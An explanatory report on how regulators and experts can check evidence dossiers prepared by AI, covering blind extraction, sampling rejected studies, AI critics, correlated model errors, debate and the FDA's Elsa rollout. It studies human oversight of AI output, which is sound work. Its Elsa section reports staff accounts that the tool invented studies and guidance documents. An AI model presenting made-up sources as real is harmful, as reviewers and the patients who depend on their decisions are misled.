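They suggest an adjustment that could suit a liver dossier. Developers can often tune an AI to make one type of error more often than another, so an agency could have it report possible harm on slight evidence. The AI would then disagree more often with a human who sees no harm, and a second human would look at those studies. This would require more tiebreaks, but the first human and the AI would less often both dismiss a sign of harm.

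### When the AI is better than the expert

One objection is that independent human judgement lowers accuracy when the AI is the better judge. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI alone averaged 87%, slightly more than either group of physicians who used it, although the difference could be due to chance. In the veterinary study, the AI was 94% accurate, while the radiologists were 90% to 91% accurate, even with its help.

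Reviews of the research have similar findings. Berger and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that humans and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians using language models did not consistently outperform the AI alone, though the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

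Four authors go further in an article described by the medical site epocrates. They argue that AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians or physician-controlled hybrids at five basic cognitive tasks. Two of the four hold commercial positions in autonomous care, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

If the AI is right on 980 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about study quality and each toxicologist is right on 900, then at the measured tiebreak rates the tree would overturn about 28 of the AI's correct answers and only about 8 of its wrong ones. The tree would be 96% accurate, compared with 98% for the AI alone, so an agency that required it to keep humans involved would be accepting 20 extra errors.

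Accountability is a common argument for having a person sign off. Berger and colleagues note that the law can hold a human expert responsible, unlike an algorithm. This is a good reason to have a named signer, but it doesn't make her judgement more accurate. If she always defers to the AI, the agency can hold her responsible for errors, but her review adds no check against them.

A stronger reply is that average accuracy can hide rare failures. An average treats all errors alike and is a poor guide to new kinds of question. An AI that is right 98% of the time could make most of its mistakes on one type of study, such as long trials that lost many patients, and repeat them in every dossier. Independent judgements can reveal such a pattern because experts would disagree with the AI more often on those studies. An agency that only saw its experts' reactions to the AI's answers could miss the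 pattern for years.

For much of a dossier, the agency can also avoid the trade-off by having the expert resolve disagreements with the AI by checking the source. If a toxicologist and the AI report different injury counts, the toxicologist can look in the paper, whereas a doctor with two possible diagnoses often has to choose between them. This procedure is blind double extraction, which Cochrane requires for outcome data, with the AI replacing one of the two reviewers.

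Suppose the AI gets 4.3% of data points wrong, and the toxicologist, working without its answers, gets 15% wrong. That is the low end of the range given earlier for human extractors. If their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on about 18 of every 100 data points:

0.043 × 0.85 + 0.957 × 0.15 ≈ 0.18.

The expert takes about 36 minutes to look up 18 values. If she then settles each disagreement with the AI correctly, she fixes 85% of the AI's errors, even though she makes more than three times as many errors as the AI. Her own errors take time to resolve but don't reach the dossier. She will fix fewer of the AI's errors if a confusing table leads them both to the same wrong value.

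This works for facts that the paper states clearly, but no paper can settle whether a trial's randomisation was sound enough or whether the evidence as a whole shows harm. On these questions someone still has to choose between two judgements, and if the AI is the better judge, choosing the human's will often be a mistake. The toxicologist could at least ask for the AI's reasons and check the facts they depend on before she overrules it.

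### What to judge first in a large dossier

Extracting a value from scratch takes longer than checking one. If it takes five minutes, extracting all 500 data points would take nearly 42 hours, compared with 17 for a full check, and the agency might as well prepare the dossier by hand. Realistically, the toxicologist can judge only part of the dossier before seeing the AI's answers. That part could be a random sample, the key studies or the criteria, but no published experiment seems to have compared the ways of choosing it.

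A random sample mainly measures the AI's accuracy. In 200 minutes, the expert could extract 40 data points without seeing the AI's values. At an error rate of 4.3%, she would expect to find one or two errors, and 92% of the dossier would remain unchecked. If the agency pooled the results from 25 dossiers, it would have 1,000 blind comparisons and about 43 AI errors, which might be enough to show what kinds of mistake the AI makes most.

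For a single decision, the expert gets more protection by extracting data from the key studies before she sees the AI's figures. Suppose five trials carry 60% of the weight in the pooled result. She would need 20 numbers, the injury counts and group sizes for both arms of each trial, and extracting them would take about 100 minutes. She could use the rest of the afternoon to judge how far she trusts each trial before she sees the AI's ratings.

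She shouldn't pick these trials from the AI's table, since a wrong entry there can make an important study look minor. Picking them by the number of patients listed for each trial in a registry would be safer. She should also include a few studies that the AI rated as unreliable, with the ratings hidden. Otherwise she could miss a harm study that has little influence only because the AI wrongly discounted it.

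The forensic rule about order suggests reading each study's methods and results tables first, then the AI's extracted values, then its quality ratings, and its draft conclusion last. The draft conclusion is the most biasing item in the dossier, but it is probably on the first page of most files.

The quickest approach is for the expert to write down her criteria before opening the dossier, including which outcomes count as liver harm, which kinds of study could detect it, which trials she expects to find, and what result would make her refuse to sign. If she has listed raised transaminases and the AI screened only for "liver injury", she can spot the mismatch before she reads any results. A written threshold for refusal also makes it harder to explain away an unfavorable result.

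Whichever part the expert judges first, the agency should keep her original answer and ask for a reason if she changes it, as the FBI does with fingerprint examiners. Suppose she first writes "possible harm" and later signs "no sign of harm". A good reason might be that she had overlooked a footnote about patients who already had hepatitis. If her only reason is that the AI disagreed, she may be deferring to it. The record can also reveal the opposite problem, an expert who never changes her mind even when the AI is right.

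Only the criteria give her any chance of noticing missing evidence, because a random sample and the key studies both come from the 34 studies the AI selected. She might catch one of the six missing studies if she happens to remember it when she lists the trials she expects.

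## Checking behind the dossier and using a second AI

Even an expert who judges first works mostly from the 34 studies the AI selected. She can look further by opening the source papers, reading some of the rejected records or running a separate search. The agency can also have a second AI check the first one's work. These checks catch different errors, and the ones that take the least effort don't find missing evidence.

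### Links from each entry to its source

In *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice*, Zhang and Fu (2026) comment on Quicker, an AI system that drafts clinical recommendations in 20 to 40 minutes. They recommend linking extracted facts to their source passages. If a link cut the checking time per data point from two minutes to 20 seconds, which is a guess, the toxicologist could check all 500 in under three hours instead of 17.

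Links to the source papers make a wrong number easy to catch. When the expert clicks on the dossier's count of 16 placebo injuries, she sees that the paper reports 6. Links help less when a count comes from the wrong dose group, because the linked passage may not mention the dose. They don't help her find the six missing studies, which have no entries in the dossier.

People rarely open links, though. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that only 1% of visits to a results page with an AI Overview led to a click on a source cited in it. Casual searchers have little reason to check, but people asked to judge accuracy don't click much either. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to evaluate answers from nine AI systems. The students checked ChatGPT's references most,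 with a click rate of about 12%.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which 26 experienced scientists and engineers at NASA edited two AI-written texts about Mars missions. They had ordinary source citations for one text and the PaperTrail interface for the other. The interface splits the AI's answers into single claims, matches each claim with evidence, and lists claims in the papers that the answer left out. With PaperTrail, participants' trust in the model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but they kept about as much of the AI's text as they did with ordinary citations. They clicked on sources and evidence about 12 times per task instead of 8, a difference that could be due to chance.

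The participants were unpaid and had about 20 minutes per task, so they may have lacked the time to act on their doubts. Editing is also a poor measure of checking, because someone who verifies ten claims and finds them all correct has no reason to change the text. The study therefore supports more strongly the claim that doubt alone doesn't change what people do than the claim that links don't help them find errors.

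Showing the passage next to the entry probably works better than linking to it. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research in which people often ignored clickable sources but engaged more with evidence built into the page. The crowdworkers who caught 82% of misspelt numbers in the emissions experiment had the source table on the same screen. The passage should also be short. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports a test in which eight people found that its brief extracts contained the right amount of information 82% of the time, far more often than longer retrieved text.

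In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. A toxicologist who opens a paper to confirm "no sign of liver harm" may likewise find a supporting sentence and stop reading.

### Sampling the excluded pile

Suppose the search did find the six missing studies, but the AI rejected them along with 2,994 irrelevant records. The toxicologist could read a random 300 of the 3,000. At 30 seconds per abstract, that takes two and a half hours. Each missing study has a 90% chance of falling outside her sample, so she will find at least one with a probability of about

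1 − 0.9^6 = 47%.

For a 95% chance, she would have to read about 1,180 records, which takes nearly ten hours.

Finding no relevant studies in the sample is weak reassurance. If the rejected pile contained 28 relevant studies, a sample of 300 would miss all of them about one time in 20 (0.9^28 ≈ 0.05). So she can't rule out that the AI rejected almost as many relevant studies as the 34 it kept.

Some missing studies aren't in the pile because the search never found them or nobody could get the full text. For *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback*, a review of research on student evaluations of teaching, Eicher and da Silva (2026) could not obtain 527 of the 1,484 papers they wanted to assess in full. A dossier should list such papers separately, since the AI has neither accepted nor rejected them. Zhang and Fu also want a short statement of which databases,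 dates and languages the search covered. The toxicologist could then see that the search was in English only, though not which studies it missed.

Reading borderline records first should find more missing studies per hour than reading a random sample. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* suggests running several models and reading the records on which they disagree, or asking each model for a probability and starting with the records near 50%. Both methods are untested, and the paper warns that several models share some misreadings.

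In Eicher and da Silva's review, two models separately decided which full papers to include. In a test sample, a human reviewer judged 38 papers relevant. One model wrongly rejected four of them, and the other rejected the same four plus one more. Someone who read only the papers the models disagreed on would have recovered one of the five. If the models' mistakes had been unrelated, both would have wrongly rejected the same paper about 0.5 times on average (38 × 4/38 × 5/38 ≈ 0.5). The sample was small and not random, and it relied on one person's judgement, but the result is still a good reason to sample the records both models rejected, as well as reading those they disagreed on.

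A plain text search of the rejected abstracts is quicker still. If the screening criteria used the term "liver injury", the toxicologist can search for "transaminase", "hepatic" and "jaundice" in a few minutes. This could recover a study the AI rejected because of its wording, but not one whose abstract never mentions the liver.

### Estimating what a second search would still miss

A separate search can find studies outside the excluded pile and help estimate how many remain unfound. The estimate uses capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

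Suppose the toxicologist searches before she opens the dossier and finds 20 relevant studies, 17 of which turn out to be among its 34. If her 20 are a fair sample of all the relevant studies, the dossier contains about 17/20, or 85%, of them. The estimated total is

34 × 20 / 17 = 40.

So about six studies are missing from the dossier. She has three of them, and neither search found the other three.

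The estimate is rough because it is based on only 20 studies. An overlap of 17 is consistent, at the 95% level, with any total from 37 (the number of studies now known) to about 50.

She can also do the calculation separately for studies that found harm and those that didn't, to test whether the dossier is skewed. For example:

| | In the dossier | In her search | In both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
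| Found harm | 6 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Found no harm | 28 | 14 | 14 | 28 |
| All | 34 | 20 | 17 | 40 |

The estimate of 12 harm studies is shaky because only three studies overlap. But the dossier includes all 14 of her reassuring studies and only three of her six harm studies. If the three missing studies were a random draw from her 20, there would be a less than 2% chance that all three were harm studies. Even without a precise total, she can see that something is wrong with the screening or the search.

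The formula assumes that a study in the dossier is no more likely than any other study to turn up in her search, which is rarely true. If she and the AI use the same databases and similar English search terms, both will find the well-indexed trials and miss the same obscure ones. The overlap is then too large and the estimated total too low, so the estimate is best read as a minimum. If 19 of her 20 studies were in the dossier, the formula would give about 36, suggesting that two studies are missing when six are. If all 20 were, it would suggest that none are missing.

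If she instead deliberately searches where the AI didn't, such as in Japanese journals or a regulator's unpublished files, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. Such a search may be the best way to find the missing studies, but its results shouldn't go into the formula. An agency that wants both would need a broad second search for the estimate and a targeted one for the missing studies. Each could take a day or more of skilled work, so the agency would probably reserve them for important decisions.

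### Checking the entries that could reverse the conclusion

Most errors in a dossier don't affect the conclusion, so a reviewer with one afternoon should look for those that would. Zhang and Fu propose a short checklist for this. Reviewers would check whether a sample of borderline studies was eligible, verify the main outcomes and effect sizes of the most influential trials, review the risk-of-bias ratings, and make sure each recommendation follows from its linked evidence. They chose these steps because Quicker, which mostly uses the older model GPT-4o, did badly on them. For example, only about 72% of the numbers it extracted were right.

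Zhang and Fu call their proposals hypotheses and have not tested them. They also don't explain how to identify the entries that could change a conclusion, but for a pooled result this takes only simple arithmetic. If a study has a share *s* of the total weight and the logarithm of its risk ratio is wrong by δ, the logarithm of the pooled ratio is wrong by *s* × δ.

Suppose the toxicologist decided in advance not to sign "no sign of liver harm" if the pooled risk ratio reached 1.2. The ratio in the dossier is 1.13. The gap on the logarithmic scale is ln 1.2 − ln 1.13 ≈ 0.06, so an error in one study can close it only if *s* × δ is at least 0.06.

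| Study's share of the weight | How far its true risk ratio must exceed the one in the dossier |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 3% | 7 times |
| 1% | 400 times |

In the earlier example, writing 16 placebo injuries instead of 6 changed a trial's risk ratio by a factor of 2.7. Assuming the trial's weight stayed the same, that error could reverse the conclusion if the trial had more than about 6% of the weight, but not if it had 1%.

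But she can't ignore the small studies, because an error can also change the weights. An extractor who confuses standard errors with standard deviations can give a study 100 times its proper weight, so a study that should have 1% of the total weight would have about half.

Software can test for both problems. For each entry, it substitutes several values the paper might really contain, such as the same number with one digit changed, the two groups' values swapped, or a standard deviation in place of a standard error. It recalculates the pooled result each time and flags the entry if any result crosses 1.2. Ten substitutions for each of 500 entries means 5,000 recalculations, which a computer can do quickly. If the software flags 40 entries, the toxicologist can check them all in 80 minutes.

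Changing one entry at a time will miss errors that matter only in combination. If the AI took every injury count from the wrong column, correcting any one of them might not reverse the result. The software should also change all entries of the same type together. It can also restore any study that the AI discounted as unreliable, because a wrong quality rating can remove more evidence than a wrong number.

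The same calculation gives the number of missing studies needed to change the conclusion. If all studies have equal weight and each harm study has a risk ratio of 2, four more harm studies would raise the pooled ratio to 2^(10/38), or 1.2. The toxicologist's second search suggested that about six harm studies are missing, so she has good reason not to sign until someone has looked for them.

### A second AI as a critic

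An agency could have another AI look for errors before the toxicologist starts. GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper in Litvak's test, so the dossier's 34 papers would cost about $10.

Two other groups planted errors in scientific papers and counted how many of them AI reviewers found. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, used papers from eight subject areas. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning.

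| Test | Errors the best system caught | Errors caught by at least one system |
|---|---|---|
| Litvak, psychology | 71% | 93% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, eight subjects | 71.6% | 83.3% (six models) |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 70.6% | not given |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 81.1% | not given |

Not every model does this well. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two older open-weight models, which caught 12.1% of planted errors, or 22.2% when told to cross-check the claims in the paper under review. Detailed instructions also helped Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent in Zubeldia and colleagues' test, which caught 28.8% of the astrophysics errors when asked only for a referee report and 61.0% when given a long list of things to check.

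The citation errors in that test, where a paper misreports what another paper found, are the most like errors in a dossier. In astrophysics, a system called Skepthical caught 46.7% of them, and no other system caught more than 26.7%. Zubeldia and colleagues built Skepthical themselves, but they plausibly explain its lead by the fact that it had to open every cited paper it was checking. Claude Code could have opened the papers too, but never did. In machine learning, where the models seemed to know the literature already, having to open the papers gave no advantage. Toxicology studies of a single drug are probably too obscure for a model to know already, so an agency should make its second AI read the sources.

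AI critics are weakest on omissions. Litvak removed the statements about preregistration and about reporting all measures from one paper, and every system in the test missed the deletions. A critic that is given only the dossier has little chance of detecting that six studies are missing.

AI critics also create work for the people who use them. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers and found 71 planted errors. Many of the other comments may have been about real flaws, but somebody has to read them all. When Nguyen and colleagues offered a review tool to the public, users liked 1.44 comments for every one they disliked, and complained mostly about false alarms and trivial points. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, most systems had false-alarm rates below 10%, but the leading systems' objections to the mathematics were wrong 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% of the time in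 machine learning.

Judging a study's quality is harder than finding a planted error. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI reviews with points from human reviews that two experts had each confirmed as correct, significant and well supported. The best model overall, Claude Opus 4.5, raised 38% of those points. If an AI critic finds no problems with a trial, that is therefore weak evidence that the trial is sound.

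There is less evidence on using AI to check a table of extracted data. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)*, planted errors in a human's data extraction and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to review it. The model found 2 of the 39 errors. The test took place in autumn 2024, with several papers in each request, so current models would probably do much better, especially if they checked one entry at a time.

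What the first AI tells the second may also matter. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had language models look for security flaws in computer code, with notes from an analysis program. Some notes were deliberately false. When notes wrongly indicated that a safety check was present, the share of real flaws the models found fell by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms did much less damage because the models often looked for the reported problem and saw that it wasn't there. Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. Having a model first check each note separately raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points for one model, but the gain for another was smaller and could be due to chance.

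A dossier contains many assurances, such as "low risk of bias" and "no liver injury". If the second AI treats them as the code reviewers did, it will examine the alarming entries and accept the reassuring ones without checking them. An agency can reduce this risk by giving the second AI only the paper and the question, then comparing its answer with the first AI's entry.

### When two models agree

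Two AIs that reach the same answer may be making the same mistake. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses to a prompt. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.56.

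To see what this does to agreement, suppose two models are each wrong on 8% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong on 0.6% of questions. With a correlation of 0.56, they are both wrong on 4.8% and both right on 88.8%, so when they agree, the chance that they are wrong is

4.8 / (4.8 + 88.8) ≈ 5%.

A second opinion has reduced the chance of error from 8% to 5%, not to below 1% as the toxicologist might assume.

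Adding more models helps less than it seems to. Hossain and colleagues estimate the number of independent judges that *n* correlated ones are worth as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation. For the three leading models, this is 3/2.12, or 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) put the value of its nine AI judges at about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items.

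Using different companies' models did not solve the problem in Hossain and colleagues' data, since errors were about as correlated across providers as between Gemini models. Errors of leading models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07, but adding small models to a panel had mixed results. On one set of questions, where the small models were much less accurate, a panel of six leading and five small models did slightly worse by majority vote than GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5% against 93.3%). On another set, where the gap in accuracy was small, the mixed panel did better (71.3% against 68.0%). A model that is much weaker than the others may be less useful for voting than for raising objections, which the toxicologist then checks against the source.

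### Arguing the other side

A second AI could also argue against the dossier's conclusion, with the toxicologist as judge. Hearing both sides may help her notice weaknesses she would have missed alone, if true claims are easier to defend than false ones.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging claims about COVID-19 went from 63.2% to 70.1% accuracy after an AI debate, but from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with a single AI adviser. The result is promising, but its relevance to dossiers depends on how often the adviser was right. Recchia and colleagues point out that several earlier debate experiments made the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. Debate can easily beat such an adviser without being better than an AI that is usually right.

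Recchia and colleagues tested the more realistic case by giving 192 people difficult questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants were told that the model was usually but not always correct. All of them could discuss the questions with GPT-4, but half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading both sides gave no overall advantage, but it did improve accuracy when GPT-4 was wrong, which is when an agency most needs a reviewer's protection. It probably also made participants somewhat more doubtful of correct answers.

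These participants lacked specialist knowledge, whereas the toxicologist may recognise a bad argument about liver enzymes. Recchia and colleagues' reanalysis of an earlier, more encouraging experiment suggests that such knowledge matters. People did well in that experiment partly because they knew things the model didn't, but this advantage shrinks as models improve.

Replacing the human judge with another AI could lose much of the benefit. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gave AI judges either a correct or a mistaken starting belief. In one debate setting, judges that started right improved from 91% to 93% accuracy, while those that started wrong fell from 13% to 8%.

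Debate also takes time, since the toxicologist has to read two arguments for every disputed point. It makes little sense for an injury count she can look up, but it suits a few judgements she can't settle by reading a single passage, such as whether a trial that lost a third of its patients can still support "no harm".

If both AIs argue from the same 34 studies, debate can expose a misread table, an unfair quality rating or an overstated conclusion, but it can't supply the six studies that neither side has. At best, the toxicologist will understand the dossier as well as someone who had read all of it, and that reader would still see harm in 6 of 34 studies instead of 12 of 40. The debate might even make her more confident, because she has now heard the case against the drug and found it weak.

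The opposing AI might still identify a well-known missing study from its training, or point out that the dossier has no studies from Japan, where the drug has been on sale longest. But an agency shouldn't count on either.

The opposing AI would be more useful if it had its own search tools, access to the excluded studies and the task of finding evidence of harm that the dossier lacks. No published experiment seems to have compared this arrangement with a debate over a shared file. The opponent would have an incentive to bring in weak studies, so the toxicologist would need to check whatever it found against the original criteria. But she would learn more from three sound studies of harm that the dossier left out than from more argument about the 34 she already has.

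## How drug regulators and evidence bodies review prepared dossiers

Long before AI, drug regulators were reviewing dossiers that others had prepared. The company that wants to sell a drug designs and runs the trials and writes the application, so regulators assume the file may be slanted. They have developed several safeguards against this.

### Safeguards against an interested applicant

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) describes the core of the review system at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company must register every trial it intends to use in an application, and the FDA lists them all in a table. Each trial's protocol must state in advance exactly how the company will collect and analyse the data. The company must then report results using those methods and submit the raw data,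 which FDA statisticians use to check the analysis.

Trial registration makes it hard for a company to leave a failed trial out of its dossier. An analysis plan fixed in advance stops the company from measuring many outcomes and presenting the best one as the main result. If a drug does nothing and a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one looks statistically significant at the usual 5% level is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). Patient-level data let a statistician recount liver injuries and see which patients the company left out.

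Inspectors also visit some trial sites and compare the submitted data with patients' records. Inside the agency, physicians, statisticians, toxicologists and other specialists write separate reviews, which keeps disagreements on record. For difficult applications, the FDA can consult an advisory committee of outside experts, though the committee's vote isn't binding.

These layers protect less when one depends on another. FDA inspectors found fraud at a site in a large safety trial of the antibiotic telithromycin (Ketek). In January 2003 the agency presented that trial to its advisory committee without mentioning the problem, and the committee recommended approval. Reports of severe liver injury followed after the drug went on sale, and in 2007 the FDA removed two of its three approved uses. Like the toxicologist with 34 studies, the advisers could not tell from their papers what was missing.

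The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has similar layers of review. Teams from national agencies lead each assessment, a committee with members from every EU country adopts an opinion, and the European Commission makes the formal decision. EMA assessors have traditionally relied more on the company's own analyses than FDA reviewers have, usually working from the company's detailed trial reports and asking for further analyses when they had doubts. The EMA did not start a pilot to test the value of analysing raw trial data itself until 2022. It has gone further than the FDA in publishing companies' trial reports, although it suspended most of that work for several years. The FDA publishes its own reviewers' reports on drugs it approves.

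### What the full record reveals

Those FDA reports allowed Turner and colleagues to compare what the agency knew about 12 antidepressants with what doctors could read in journals.

| | FDA reviews | Journals |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 51 |
| Trials with a positive result | 38 (51%) | 48 (94%) |
| Average effect of the drugs | 0.31 | 0.41 |

The effect is the difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation. It looked about a third larger in the journals.

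Two kinds of distortion produced the 94%. Journals published 37 of the 38 positive trials but only 14 of the 36 that the FDA had judged negative or questionable. That selection alone would have raised the positive share from 51% to 73% (37 of 51). The rest of the increase came from 11 of those 14 trials, which the articles presented as positive despite the FDA's judgement. Nine of those articles left out the disappointing result for the protocol's main outcome, and the other two gave it less prominence than a better result.

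An AI that searched the journals perfectly and copied every number correctly would therefore report that 94% of the trials had worked. A reviewer who checked each entry against its article would find no mistakes. She would need the FDA's table of trials to notice the 23 unpublished ones, and the FDA's analysis to notice the 11 whose published results differed from the FDA's.

An AI that read only abstracts would do worse. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* extended the comparison to 105 trials. Journals had published 25 of the trials with negative or questionable results, ten of them as positive. Five of the other 15 had abstracts that concluded the treatment was effective.

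Reporting has since improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had reported 47% of the negative trials in line with the FDA's judgement, up from 11% for the older drugs, and the exaggeration of the effect had fallen from 0.10 to 0.05. For vilazodone, however, journals had published both positive trials and none of the five negative ones, so a journal search would have found only two of the seven trials the FDA knew about, both of them successes.

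This evidence covers only whether one class of drugs works, so it doesn't show how often journals hide harms. The FDA's record also omits trials that companies run after approval, when a rare liver injury may first show up. Outsiders may not see everything in that record. For *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, researchers requested the FDA's files on six antidepressants, but the release lacked the average improvement for nine trials in which the drug had not significantly beaten placebo. The researchers found data for four of the nine on a company's website.

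### Copied text in the glyphosate assessment

A regulator with access to the full record may still rely on the applicant's account of it. Critics alleged that this happened, with no AI involved, when the EU considered renewing its approval of glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) drafted the health assessment, working from a dossier by Monsanto and other manufacturers.

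In January 2019 Stefan Weber, a plagiarism researcher, and Helmut Burtscher-Schaden, a biochemist at an environmental group that had campaigned against glyphosate, compared the two texts for members of the European Parliament. In the chapters on published health studies, they classed about half of the BfR's text as plagiarised from the dossier. The copied passages included the industry's explanation of how it had evaluated the studies, which the BfR presented as its own approach.

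The BfR rejected the accusation. It replied that it had done its own assessment, and that assessors commonly adopt an applicant's wording after checking it and agreeing with it.

The overlap can't settle who was right, because an assessor who reads every study and agrees with the summary may also leave it unchanged. The BfR rubber-stamped the dossier only if it would have adopted the text even with a material error in it. The copied account of the method is more troubling than the copied study summaries, because it was supposed to describe what the assessors themselves had done. Even so, the copying doesn't show that they skipped the work. Records of which studies they opened, or of applicant errors they corrected, would have been better evidence.

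As AI drafts improve, comparing texts will reveal less still, because even a careful reviewer will change very little.

### The FDA's AI from Elsa to HALO

On 2 June 2025, the FDA launched Elsa, an internal assistant built on a language model that could, among other things, summarise reports of adverse events. The agency said staff were already using it to speed up reviews of trial protocols, shorten scientific evaluations and pick targets for inspection. Commissioner Marty Makary quoted a reviewer who said that a job of two to three days now took six minutes. Six minutes is too short to check two days' worth of material, so either the figure excluded checking or the reviewer did little of it.

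Early reactions to Elsa, the FDA's AI tool, varied. Al-Faruque (2025) interviewed several anonymous officials for *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*. Two senior officials said Elsa named the previous commissioner when asked who ran the agency. A reviewer uploaded test reports, asked Elsa questions about them, checked the answers and found only two minor mistakes.

More serious complaints followed in July. CNN spoke to six current and former employees, and according to Gizmodo, three of them said Elsa made up studies. The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents* quotes one employee who called anything "you don't have time to double-check" unreliable. In NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*, a reviewer says Elsa invented FDA guidance documents so convincing that colleagues searched the agency's network for them.

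The agency's answers about whether Elsa could hallucinate were inconsistent. In June its chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, had said that Elsa "can't hallucinate" when staff worked on documents, because the system forced it to cite them. He later clarified that Elsa could still hallucinate when used without a document library, according to RAPS's *FDA* (2025), a news report from a society of regulatory professionals. After the CNN report, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, told NOTUS that language models "inherently hallucinate" and that the FDA had therefore added guardrails, disclaimers and training.

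Even the narrower claim is too strong, since a model can cite a real document that doesn't support its statement. But the staff accounts don't establish an error rate, because they come from a few anonymous people and mostly concern invented references, which are the easiest errors to notice. The software has also changed. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) reports that the FDA replaced the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini.

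In December 2025 the FDA gave all staff the option of using AI agents for multi-step tasks, including parts of pre-market review. On 6 May 2026 it launched version 4.0 of Elsa, its AI assistant, and HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's sources of application and submission data. The FDA began connecting the two so that staff could query the data through Elsa without uploading documents.

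This could save a lot of tedious work. Officials at a conference that month said staff used to spend about half their time gathering the information they needed for a review (Turow, 2026, *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*). But a reviewer who queries HALO relies on the software to find the relevant files, while the satisfied reviewer of 2025 chose the test reports and knew exactly what Elsa had read. The officials stressed that the system keeps an audit trail, which can show what the AI retrieved but won't identify relevant files it missed.

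One use they described closely resembles the liver case. Steven Musser, a senior official for food research, said that the FDA uses AI to help assess from published literature how toxic substances are. He warned that the AI doesn't judge the quality of the evidence, so it might report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three did not, without considering which studies were sound. If published toxicology is as selective as the antidepressant literature was, the counts themselves could mislead.

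### How much of the FDA's reviewing involves AI

In April 2026 Makary said that 90% of the agency's reviewers used Elsa. Sidley's *FDA’s Elsa at Eleven Months* reports that HHS Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. testified that month that more than 90% were using AI to accelerate drug approvals. Makary described a more modest role for AI. According to RAPS's *Makary stresses urgency to approve new treatments quickly* (2026), he said reviewers mostly used Elsa as a checklist to see whether an application was complete, and that AI would not make approval decisions.

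He also said that Elsa had cut this first screening from 60 days to two minutes. The FDA has 60 days to tell a company whether its application is complete, so he was comparing a deadline with a computer's running time. That comparison doesn't show how many hours of work the AI saved.

In Healthcare Brew's *FDA Commissioner Marty Makary talks the ‘AI revolution’ at the agency* (2026), Makary also said that AI tools had saved more than 14,000 staff a total of 17,000 hours, over a period he did not specify. That is about 1.2 hours each. Unless the period was very short, most people at the FDA were probably using AI for small tasks in early 2026, and few can have been signing whole dossiers that AI had prepared. Elsa 4.0 and HALO came later and may have changed this.

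### What is public about checking

The FDA has described its checks in general terms. Elsa's screen displays a notice that users must verify its responses and that human experts must make all regulatory decisions. Staff receive training and pop-up reminders, and their work passes through several layers of review. The FDA's strongest claim, in the announcement of Elsa 4.0, is that human experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". The announcement doesn't explain what verifying involves, such as whether a reviewer must open the source of every number or can read a summary and find it plausible.

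The agency also tests the software. Turow mentions REN Bench, an automated framework that compares language models' output with the FDA's own datasets. FDA's *Large Language Models for Interrogating Drug Labels* (2026) announced a talk on an accuracy benchmark that researchers had built with the agency's generic drugs office. Such tests can estimate the AI's error rate but not the catch rate, which the agency also needs to know. None of these public descriptions gives a catch rate.

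In Elsa's first month, Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School said in BioSpace's *FDA’s AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality* that having a human review everything sounds as if it should work, but research suggests it's harder than that. He added that letting a model look up documents may reduce its errors but make the remaining ones harder to spot.

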